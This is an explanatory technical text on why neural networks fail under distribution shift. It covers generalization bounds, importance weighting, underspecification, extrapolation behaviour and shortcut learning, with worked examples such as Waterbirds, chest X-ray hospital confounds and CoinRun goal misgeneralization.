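If the correct answers have changed, as they would after a ban on right turns at red lights, no single classifier can be right on both the training data and the new data, so $\lambda$ is large.

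The middle term depends on how often classifiers disagree with one another:

$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

Suppose two classifiers disagree on 1% of training inputs and 40% of deployment inputs. The choice between them hardly matters in training, but in deployment one of them is wrong on every input where they disagree, and the training data gave us little reason to prefer either. The gap between their two disagreement rates is 39 percentage points, and half the divergence is the largest such gap over all pairs of classifiers in $H$.

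The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment is at most their rate in training plus $\tfrac12 d$. And in training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\epsilon_P(h)+\epsilon_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound. If the ordinary error is 2%, half the divergence is 10 points and $\lambda$ is 3%, then the error in deployment is at most 15%. (These figures are invented.)

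### Why the bound is rarely usable

A developer can estimate the divergence without labels from the new place by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that this gives a lower limit on $d$, while the bound needs an upper one. They also point out that finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable even for simple linear models. Estimating $\lambda$ does require labels from the new place, and a developer with enough of those could train on them directly.

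The team tried their theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the new domain and linear classifiers that counted 1,600 common words and word pairs. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. We can see how far off it was from the sampling term, which with 95% confidence is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log 40}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled reviews from each domain and $v$ measures the flexibility of the classifiers (here 1,601). With 5,000 reviews from each domain, the term comes to about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews from each. The estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was also well above one half on its own, and one half is the error rate of a coin toss.

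The theory still worked as a rough guide. Classifiers trained on reviews of more distant kinds of product made more errors on clothing reviews. When the team added some labelled clothing reviews to the training data, the mixture that minimised an approximation of the bound also gave low error in practice.

For a neural network, the divergence alone can make the bound useless. Suppose a network is flexible enough to tell night pictures from daytime ones. Then $H$ contains a classifier that outputs "yes" for every night picture and "no" for every daytime one, and presumably also one that always outputs "no". These two never disagree by day and always disagree by night, so half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. A pedestrian detector with this design may still work well at night, but the bound has to cover every classifier in $H$, including ones that no sensible training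 run would produce. A less flexible $H$ would shrink the divergence, but it might contain no classifier that does well both by day and by night, which would increase $\lambda$.

### Reweighting the training data

In a pure covariate shift, where the inputs change in frequency and the right answers don't, we can do better than a bound. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the frequencies of an input in training and deployment, and let $L(x)$ be the network's average loss on that input, which is the same in both. Then

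$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x q(x)L(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

We can use the old data in place of the new if we weight each case by how much more or less common it has become, a method called importance weighting.

In the pedestrian detector example, rare cases went from 1% of the mix to 50%, so each gets a weight of 50. Common cases went from 99% to 50%, so each gets a weight of about 0.505. In the original held-out set of 10,000, the 99 errors on common cases now count as 50 and the 40 errors on rare cases count as 2,000. The total is 2,050, or 20.5%, which matches the deployment error we calculated earlier. A developer who knew the new proportions could have calculated this error without any new pictures. The same weights can be used in the training loss, so that a mistake on a rare case counts about a hundred times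 as much as one on a common case.

Although the estimate uses 10,000 cases, it depends almost entirely on the 100 rare ones, so its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. With 10,000 fresh cases from the new place, the standard error would be 0.4. Weighting may also have little effect on a network that can fit every training example, because once the loss on each example is zero, multiplying the losses by different weights leaves them at zero.

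With photographs, nobody knows $p(x)$ or $q(x)$, but a developer can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a probability $s(x)$ that an input is new, the weight is $s(x)/(1-s(x))$. This works best when the two sets overlap heavily. If the classifier can separate them almost perfectly, nearly all the old examples get weights close to zero, and the result depends on a handful of them.

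### Where training has no examples

If an input never occurs in training, $p(x)$ is zero, so the weight is undefined and there is no example to count more heavily. Zhao gives a simple proof that no method can overcome this without a further assumption.

Suppose a set of inputs, $A$, never occurs in training but makes up 10% of deployment cases. Suppose also that two possible worlds have the same right answers outside $A$ and opposite ones inside it. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a training procedure that uses only those data produces the same classifier. Each answer the classifier gives inside $A$ is right in one world and wrong in the other. As a share of all deployment cases, its errors inside $A$ therefore add up to 10% across the two worlds, so they must reach at least 5% in one of them.

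No malicious opponent chooses the meanings of real road signs. A new sign may resemble familiar ones, and a network may read it correctly. The proof shows only that the training data alone can't justify expecting this, and that we also need some assumption about how the world is arranged.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) shows what one such assumption can achieve. It considers smooth functions of very many inputs and proves that, for certain restricted classes of them, a method can learn from one region and make stable predictions in a larger one, though it learns more slowly. For functions of a single input, the error inside the training region can fall exponentially with the number of terms $n$ in the approximation, but stable prediction outside requires accepting an error that falls only like a power of $n$, such as $1/n^2$. With infinitely many inputs, the error inside falls like a power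 anyway, so predicting outside slows learning comparatively little. One of the main results also requires knowing in advance how the function's dependence differs from one input to another, which nobody knows for the function from camera images to "pedestrian".

Zhao also describes a newer approach called testable learning. The learner gets labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, and it must either produce a classifier with low error or reject the deployment data as too different. The learner therefore doesn't have to assume in advance that the shift is harmless, but a rejection leaves the user without a classifier.

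### Many networks fit the same data

The two worlds in Zhao's proof share one set of training data. Even with one world and one set of data, training can produce many different networks that fit equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out error. When those models behave differently elsewhere, the held-out test can't help us choose between them.

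D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on a disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the case counts determine only that difference. To use our own figures, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. A program that fits the early counts will return one pair or another depending on where its search starts. D'Amour and colleagues found forecasts whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

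They then ran the same kind of check on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures, thirty times, varying the seed and how they set the new weights. They tested all the networks on the ordinary ImageNet test set, four corruptions from ImageNet-C at full strength, and ObjectNet.

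| Mean accuracy in % (standard deviation between runs) | ImageNet | Pixelation | Contrast | Motion blur | Brightness | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50 runs | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 10.0 (0.7) | 60.7 (0.3) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT, 30 runs | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 51.5 (0.8) | 72.3 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The fifty ResNets scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores on pixelated pictures varied more than twenty times as much. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the fifty would be about 11 points apart. Ordinary accuracy did not help predict which networks would do well on a corruption, since every correlation was compatible with zero. Networks that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another.

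Models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. On average, a pair of the ResNets gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet pictures. Pairs disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

The table also shows that underspecification of this kind leaves most of the drop in performance unexplained, because most of it was common to all fifty networks. The average ResNet lost 56 points on pixelated pictures, and no seed came close to avoiding that. On ObjectNet, the drop was 50 points and varied little between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a few of the models that would fit the data, so a more robust network may exist that this training procedure never reaches. Comparing seeds can't by itself explain why training keeps favouring some solutions over others.

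The same team distinguishes underspecification from cases where a bad rule improves performance on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks do help predict the diagnosis, so the best possible classifier for those photographs would use them, and retraining with a new random seed shouldn't remove the fault. With underspecification, a good solution may score just as well as a bad one, so which one the developer gets is partly luck.

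A medical example shows how such luck could escape notice. The team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again with different seeds, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from training. Their scores varied more on that camera than on the standard test. Chance was an unlikely explanation ($p=0.007$), even allowing for the smaller number of pictures from the new camera (287, against 3,712 in the standard test). Two of the networks assigned nearly the same probabilities of disease, relative to its actual frequency, on all four familiar cameras, but behaved quite differently on the fifth. A hospital that compared these two only on the familiar cameras would have had no basis for choosing between them.

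Linear models can be underspecified too. The team also built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the team grouped these into clusters and gave each model a different selection of one variant per cluster. The models did about equally well on British people, who supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied much more on a group that the researchers classed as non-British, and a model's rank on the first group was a poor guide to its rank on the second (the rank correlation was 0.135).

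### What a network does far from its data

The training data may leave a network's behaviour elsewhere open, but the network still has to output something, and its output depends partly on how it is built. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn a number $z$ into $\max(0,z)$. The graph of this function is two straight lines with a bend at zero. Adding such functions together and feeding them into one another produces more bends, but the pieces between them stay straight. A finite number of units produces a finite number of bends, so an input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually passes the last bend, and the output follows a straight line from there on.

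In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ReLU networks often become nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data. They trained networks on curved functions, and straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs beyond the training data. They also proved that the slope approaches a fixed value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments showed the same pattern in deeper networks of ordinary width.

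Suppose a network learns $x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1. At the right-hand edge the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues in a straight line from there, its output is

$$1+2(x-1)=2x-1$$

At $x=3$ this gives 5, and the true value is 9. At $x=10$ it gives 19 instead of 100.

Fitting the curve more closely inside the training range does little to reduce the error outside it. Suppose the network approximates $y=x^2$ with straight pieces of width $h$, each joining two points on the curve. Its largest error between −1 and 1, where the training and held-out examples lie, is $h^2/4$. The last piece has slope $2-h$, so at $x=3$ the network outputs $5-2h$, while the true value is 9. With $h=0.5$, the largest error inside the range is 0.06 and the output at 3 is 4. With $h=0.01$, the largest error inside the range is 0.000025 and the output at 3 is 4.98. The held-out error is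 2,500 times smaller, but the error at 3 has only fallen from 5 to just over 4. No further improvement in the fit will bring it below 4. To follow the curve beyond $x=1$, the network would need more bends there, but those bends wouldn't reduce its training error.

ReLU networks can do well outside their training data if the function they must learn is a straight line along every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network, given enough examples, learns a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in all directions. When they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one constant, the networks extrapolated badly. They suggest that misleading cues cause trouble for a similar reason. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the collection has no examples in the direction "camel, but no desert".

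A network's design affects what it does outside its training data. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer version did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Design also matters in a more useful task, finding the shortest route through a road network. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the road from there, then taking the minimum of these totals. If engineers build the minimum into the network, it only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could handle larger maps and longer roads than those in training. But the engineers had to know the form of the answer beforehand, and nobody knows it for recognising a pedestrian.

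### Drifting towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) often found that outputs tended to move towards a constant as pictures or texts became less like the training data. One might instead expect extreme outputs for very unfamiliar inputs, because a straight line with any slope grows without limit.

The constant was usually close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. With squared error, that is the average of the training answers. For a classifier, it is the list of class frequencies, so the output of a network trained on 70% bottles and 30% cans would drift towards "70% bottle, 30% can" whatever the picture showed. The team found this pattern on eight datasets and with three loss functions, in both convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) and transformers.

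Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signal by its weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the weights of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in which the training signals vary. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that points partly in other directions, so the weights let less of it through. After several layers little of the signal is left, and the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage with rotated digits and noisy photographs. They also calculated what the later layers would output if the signal were zero. The result was close to the best constant answer, which is the output that would give the lowest training error if the network had to answer every input the same way.

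These findings are compatible with the straight-line result because the two teams moved away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so the signal can't fade as the inputs grow. Rotating a digit changes the pattern of the pixels but barely changes their brightness. A camera has a maximum brightness, so changes in pattern are probably more relevant to vision.

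A constant answer is also no more accurate than a straight line. In the $x^2$ example, with training inputs spread evenly, the best constant is 1/3, which is further from the correct answer of 9 than the line's answer of 5. The advantage of a constant is that a developer can sometimes choose a loss that makes it cautious. In one experiment, a model had to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ on average, so a model that falls back on the constant will decline. For a steering network trained with squared error, however, the constant would be the average steering angle of its training drives, which could take the car off the road on a bend.

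Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and say they can't yet specify when a network's outputs will drift towards the constant. Their main results are also averages over whole test sets. The average output for a set of unusual images can move towards the constant even when the network labels some of them wrongly with high confidence.

### Is every test picture an extrapolation?

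People often explain these failures by saying that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. Whether that is true depends on how the two terms are defined. A common definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which for points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Predicting at a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting at one outside it is extrapolation.

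*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argued that networks practically never interpolate by this definition. An image is a point with one coordinate for every pixel value, so even the small pictures in CIFAR have 3,072 dimensions. With so many dimensions, almost all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains about 3% of its volume in three dimensions and more than 99% in 500. A new point therefore nearly always falls near the edge, where it can easily land outside the hull of the earlier points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* had made the same observation in 2020 and credited it to a textbook.

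Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the earlier points if there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. At $d=100$, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

Networks convert a picture's raw pixels into a shorter list of features, but test pictures can still lie outside the hull of the training pictures when described by those features. The team checked this with a trained ResNet-18, which represents each picture by 512 features. With ten randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test pictures lay inside the hull. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise found that image classification requires considerable extrapolation in a space of 64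 features, though it describes the extent of extrapolation in such tasks as limited.

This does refute the idea that networks succeed because their test cases lie inside the hull. ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, and if practically all of the pictures lie outside the hull, their position relative to it can't explain which ones the network gets right. Saying that "the network was extrapolating" also doesn't explain a crash or a wrong diagnosis, since the network was extrapolating when nothing went wrong too.

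Balestriero and colleagues' result doesn't refute the claim that networks do worse on unfamiliar material, because a point can be outside the convex hull of the training data and still be familiar. If a thousand training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle falls outside their hull, since the hull is a polygon whose sides cut just inside the curve. Yet the new point has close neighbours on both sides, and most people would call predicting its value interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues tested a similar curve in more dimensions and found that the hull needs an enormous number of training points to contain new ones, even though the data vary in only one way. The number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. Their result therefore depends heavily on defining interpolation as falling inside the hull, which ignores how close the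 neighbours are.

Being outside the hull is different from being out-of-distribution. Ordinary ImageNet test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so the usual statistical guarantee for held-out error covers them whether or not they fall inside the hull. To measure how far a test set differs from the training distribution, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the test set from the training set and recorded how confidently it could do so. Ordinary held-out pictures score about 0.5, because the classifier has nothing to tell them apart by, and a set it can separate perfectly scores 1. Nearly all the pictures in both kinds of test set fall outside the hull, so the hull can't be used to distinguish them.

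## Why do networks rely on cues that stop working?

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty ResNet-50s with different random seeds, and all of them did badly on pixelated pictures. Many different rules fit the ImageNet training photographs, yet training seems to arrive at similar rules each time. These rules often depend on a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The background of a photograph is a common example.

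### Several rules for one set of pictures

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the team removed the link between shape and position, the network did no better than guessing.

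At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could go by the outline, by the corner, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three have the same loss and score equally well on a held-out set with the same arrangement. A person would assume the outline is what matters, but nothing in the pictures or labels shows this.

The corner is also much easier to compute. A network can add up the brightness in the two star corners, subtract the brightness in the other two, and check the sign. Recognising an outline takes more work because the same outline covers different pixels depending on where it appears. How easy a rule is to compute also depends on the network's design. This network had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights all over the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would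 have prevented the network from learning the corner rule.

Testing a network on held-out examples exposes rules that fit only the training examples, but it doesn't expose shortcuts, because the cue still predicts the answer in the held-out set. Finding a shortcut requires a transfer test, which uses data where the cue no longer predicts the answer. Geirhos and colleagues add that networks with shortcuts do generalise, but in ways nobody intended. For instance, standard networks confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar", although people see no guitar in them.

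### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created a data set called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, are pictured on an ocean or lake and the other 5% in a forest. The proportions are reversed for landbirds.

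A classifier could use only the background and label a bird "waterbird" whenever the picture shows water. It would be right about every bird on its usual background and wrong about every other bird, so its accuracy would equal the share of pictures with the usual background. That share is 95% in the training mix, 50% in a test set split evenly between usual and unusual backgrounds, and 0% in a set with only unusual ones.

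Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify birds. After one pass through the training images, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average, weighted to match the training mix, and 6.7% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that used only the background would score 95% and 0%, so at this stage the network was relying almost entirely on the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst combination.

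A network that uses only the background can classify at most 95% of the training pictures correctly. The fully trained network must have used something else for the remaining 240 or so, 56 of which show waterbirds on land. It could have learned to recognise the birds or memorised individual photographs, and its 60% accuracy on new pictures suggests it did some of both.

As with the pedestrian detector, an ordinary held-out set would hardly reveal the problem, because it would have the same mix of pictures as the training data, with only about 12 in 1,000 showing waterbirds on land.

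Some of the apparent failures in the worst group may be correct answers marked wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites a known labelling error in Waterbirds, in which three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". A network that calls one of these birds a landbird when it appears in a forest is marked wrong. But Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in data that had not been pasted together from separate images. A network that sorted celebrity photographs into blond and dark hair scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. A language model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, in a dataset where contradictions often contain words like "never". It scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group, with examples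 grouped by the correct answer and by whether they contained a negation.

### The preference for simple cues

A network that recognised the birds themselves would be more accurate than one that relied on the background, even on the training mix, so it is not obvious why networks learn the background first. The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests how strong this tendency is. It defines a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the cue allows. The boundary needs only one piece if the two classes lie on either side of a single point along some axis, but four if they alternate in five bands.

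In one artificial data set, each example had 50 numbers, and any one of them was enough to predict the class perfectly. The first number needed one cut to separate the classes, while each of the other 49 needed four. After training, the researchers shuffled numbers between examples to break their link with the class. Shuffling the first number reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling all 49 others had no effect on the networks' answers. The networks were able to learn the harder cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the first number before training. In another data set, the easiest cue divided the classes into five bands and the rest divided them into seven, and the networks relied entirely on the five-band cue.

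The team then made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the simple cue was random for one example in ten, so it could predict the class only 95% of the time, while each of the harder cues was always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples from the same distribution. Networks trained without the simple cue scored 100%, so adding it made them less accurate. Trying many different training settings didn't help.

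Most of these cues are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that no general, rigorous definition of a "feature" exists, so researchers have studied extreme simplicity bias in data where they could define the features themselves. Nobody can count the straight pieces needed to separate photographs of gulls from photographs of sparrows, for example, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the misleading cues in real photographs are simple in their sense. The bird network made some use of the birds by the end of training, which suggests that the bias is usually less extreme outside artificial data.

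### How a learned cue removes the signal for others

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) discusses a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the games in the book. Training works by reducing errors, so it then does almost nothing to make the network learn chess. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect.

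We can see it in the usual loss function for two classes, called cross-entropy. Let $m$ be the network's margin on an example, which is positive if the answer is right and larger if the network is more confident. The loss and the strength of its pull on the weights are

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})\qquad\qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start of training, the margin $m$ is about 0 and the pull is 0.5. Once a cue has raised the margin to 5, the pull drops to 0.007. Any other cue in that example then gets about 1/75 of its original training signal, however informative it is.

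In a simplified version of Waterbirds, suppose that a network can use two cues, the background, which is right 95% of the time, and the bird, which is always right. If the network learns the background first, its loss is lowest when the margin is $\log 19\approx2.9$ on matched pictures and $-2.9$ on mismatched ones. The pull is then 0.05 on each matched picture and 0.95 on each mismatched one. The average pull towards the bird cue is

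$$0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95=0.095$$

The remaining signal for learning the bird cue is about a fifth of its initial value, and half of it comes from the 5% of pictures with the wrong background. The network can still learn the cue from this signal, but more slowly. A large network can also memorise those few pictures, and then they stop contributing to the signal too. That would fit the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose network classified every training picture correctly but only 60% of new pictures in the group where it did worst.

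*Gradient Starvation* proves more generally that when two cues occur in the same examples, strengthening the stronger cue reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers only two classes and an idealised, infinitely wide network. In an experiment with an ordinary small network, the researchers shifted two curved clouds of points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then stopped using the points' vertical position. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard precautions against overfitting did not change this.

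Geirhos and colleagues mention a parallel in animals called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second cue predicts the food equally well.

Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest cue in training stays reliable after deployment, ignoring weaker cues may keep the network from fitting noise.

### Texture and shape

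People mostly recognise objects by shape, and many researchers had assumed that image networks do too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 1,280 pictures made so that shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The pictures combined only objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly when shown separately. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

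| | Share of decisions that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These shares exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. There were many of these because some of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The comparison is still more informative than the team's test with plain outlines. Networks do badly on outlines, but that could be because line drawings look nothing like photographs.

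Texture is a useful cue on ImageNet. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue, and the patch network scored only 10% on these. An ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in 81% of its decisions when trained on the repainted pictures, compared with 22% when trained on the originals. ResNet-50's design therefore doesn't force it to rely on texture.

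With no other training, the shape-based network classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the usual network. It was more accurate than the usual network on pictures with most kinds of distortion, but less accurate on blurred ones.

### The hospital in the X-ray

Shortcuts can be hard to find in medical images because people often don't know what to look for. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health, and 1.0% from Indiana University.

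Researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia using scans from both Mount Sinai and NIH. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from Mount Sinai and NIH, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

Knowing which hospital a scan came from is enough for a high score on the pooled data. About 91.5% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of those without came from the NIH. Suppose a program ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. In a random pair of one scan with pneumonia and one without, the two come from the same system 25.2% of the time, and the program has to guess. Its AUC is

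$$0.915\times0.799+\tfrac12\times0.252\approx0.857$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test scans. They also trained a network to identify which hospital system a scan came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans.

The pneumonia network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. The pooled score of 0.931 is higher than both because it includes comparisons between patients from different systems, where the hospital indicates which patient is more likely to have pneumonia. In another experiment, the team drew equal numbers of patients from both systems and varied only how common pneumonia was in each. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network trained on that data did better on pooled scans than one trained on balanced data, but the advantage did not carry over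 to scans from Indiana.

Geirhos and colleagues, in their paper on shortcut learning, describe this network as having learned little about pneumonia. That seems too strong, since its scores of 0.733 and 0.805 are well above chance and recognizing the hospital can't explain them. Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the true value behind the score of 0.815 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. That score was also higher than the Indiana scores of the networks trained on one system alone (0.725 and 0.756). Pooling the data probably didn't make the network worse in a new hospital, but it made the test score a poor guide to how well the network would do there.

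### The coin at the end of the level

Networks that choose actions also learn shortcuts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent often missed it and went to the end of the level.

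Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout player could no longer play once lines appeared on the screen. The CoinRun agent still got through the level competently but headed for the wrong place. In training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same points in every level, so adding more levels of the same kind can't separate the two goals. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right, and that agent also learned the wrong goal.

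The agent failed less often when some of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could collect coins anywhere in the level even if training only varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20%. Presumably, running to the wall no longer guaranteed touching the coin, so the two rules stopped earning the same points.

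### Recent evidence from image networks

Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found a strong preference for easy cues in a medical task. They imaged slices of prostate tissue with an infrared microscope, which records chemical information in ten channels. They then stained the same slices with the usual dyes and photographed them in colour. Separate ResNet-50s learned to find tumours in each kind of image. The infrared images contain more information, but the network trained on them was right 76.4% of the time on new patients, compared with 83.9% for the stained images.

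To check that the infrared images contained what the network needed, the team used another network to convert them into imitation stained images. A classifier trained on these scored 83.2%, so the original infrared network had evidently left useful information unused. The team also retrained the infrared network after averaging each image into a single spectrum, which removes all spatial detail. Its accuracy fell by less than half a point, while the stained-image network lost more than 20 points under the same treatment. The infrared network had learned to rely on the overall chemical signal and made little use of the arrangement of the tissue. The margins of error on the two main scores are wide (about 4 or 5 points each way), but the averaging experiment independently supports this explanation.

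Chou and colleagues compared networks that had nearly equal ordinary accuracy but adapted very differently to new classes. They looked for signs in the original data that a network would adapt poorly. A network's features for the pictures of one class form a cloud of points, and networks whose clouds varied in fewer directions relevant to the task tended to do worse on the new classes. This is only a correlation, but the team suggests that these networks' features had become too specialised, which would fit the idea that training discards unneeded cues.

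Both papers study image classifiers that are small by 2026 standards. The papers are evidence that the problem persists in networks people still use, but not that the largest current models have it to the same degree.

### Are the data to blame?

These networks arguably did what their developers trained them to do. Water does predict waterbirds, and a doctor would also want to know that a patient came from a ward full of pneumonia cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) makes a similar argument about adversarial examples. As Geirhos and colleagues describe it, the tiny changes that fool a network alter patterns that predict the class well but are invisible to people. On this view, the network has made no statistical mistake, and the developer should have supplied different data or a different objective.

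Training data sometimes gives a network no reason to prefer the cue that will keep working. The training levels of the video game CoinRun gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the wall. In Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, the shortcut was the better cue during training. The designers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while its colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures. In the test set, the colour matched only 10% of the time. *Gradient Starvation* reports that a standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. A modified loss raised the test score to 68.4% but lowered training accuracy to 70.0%. Nothing in the training data shows that the colours will change, so the developer has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile.

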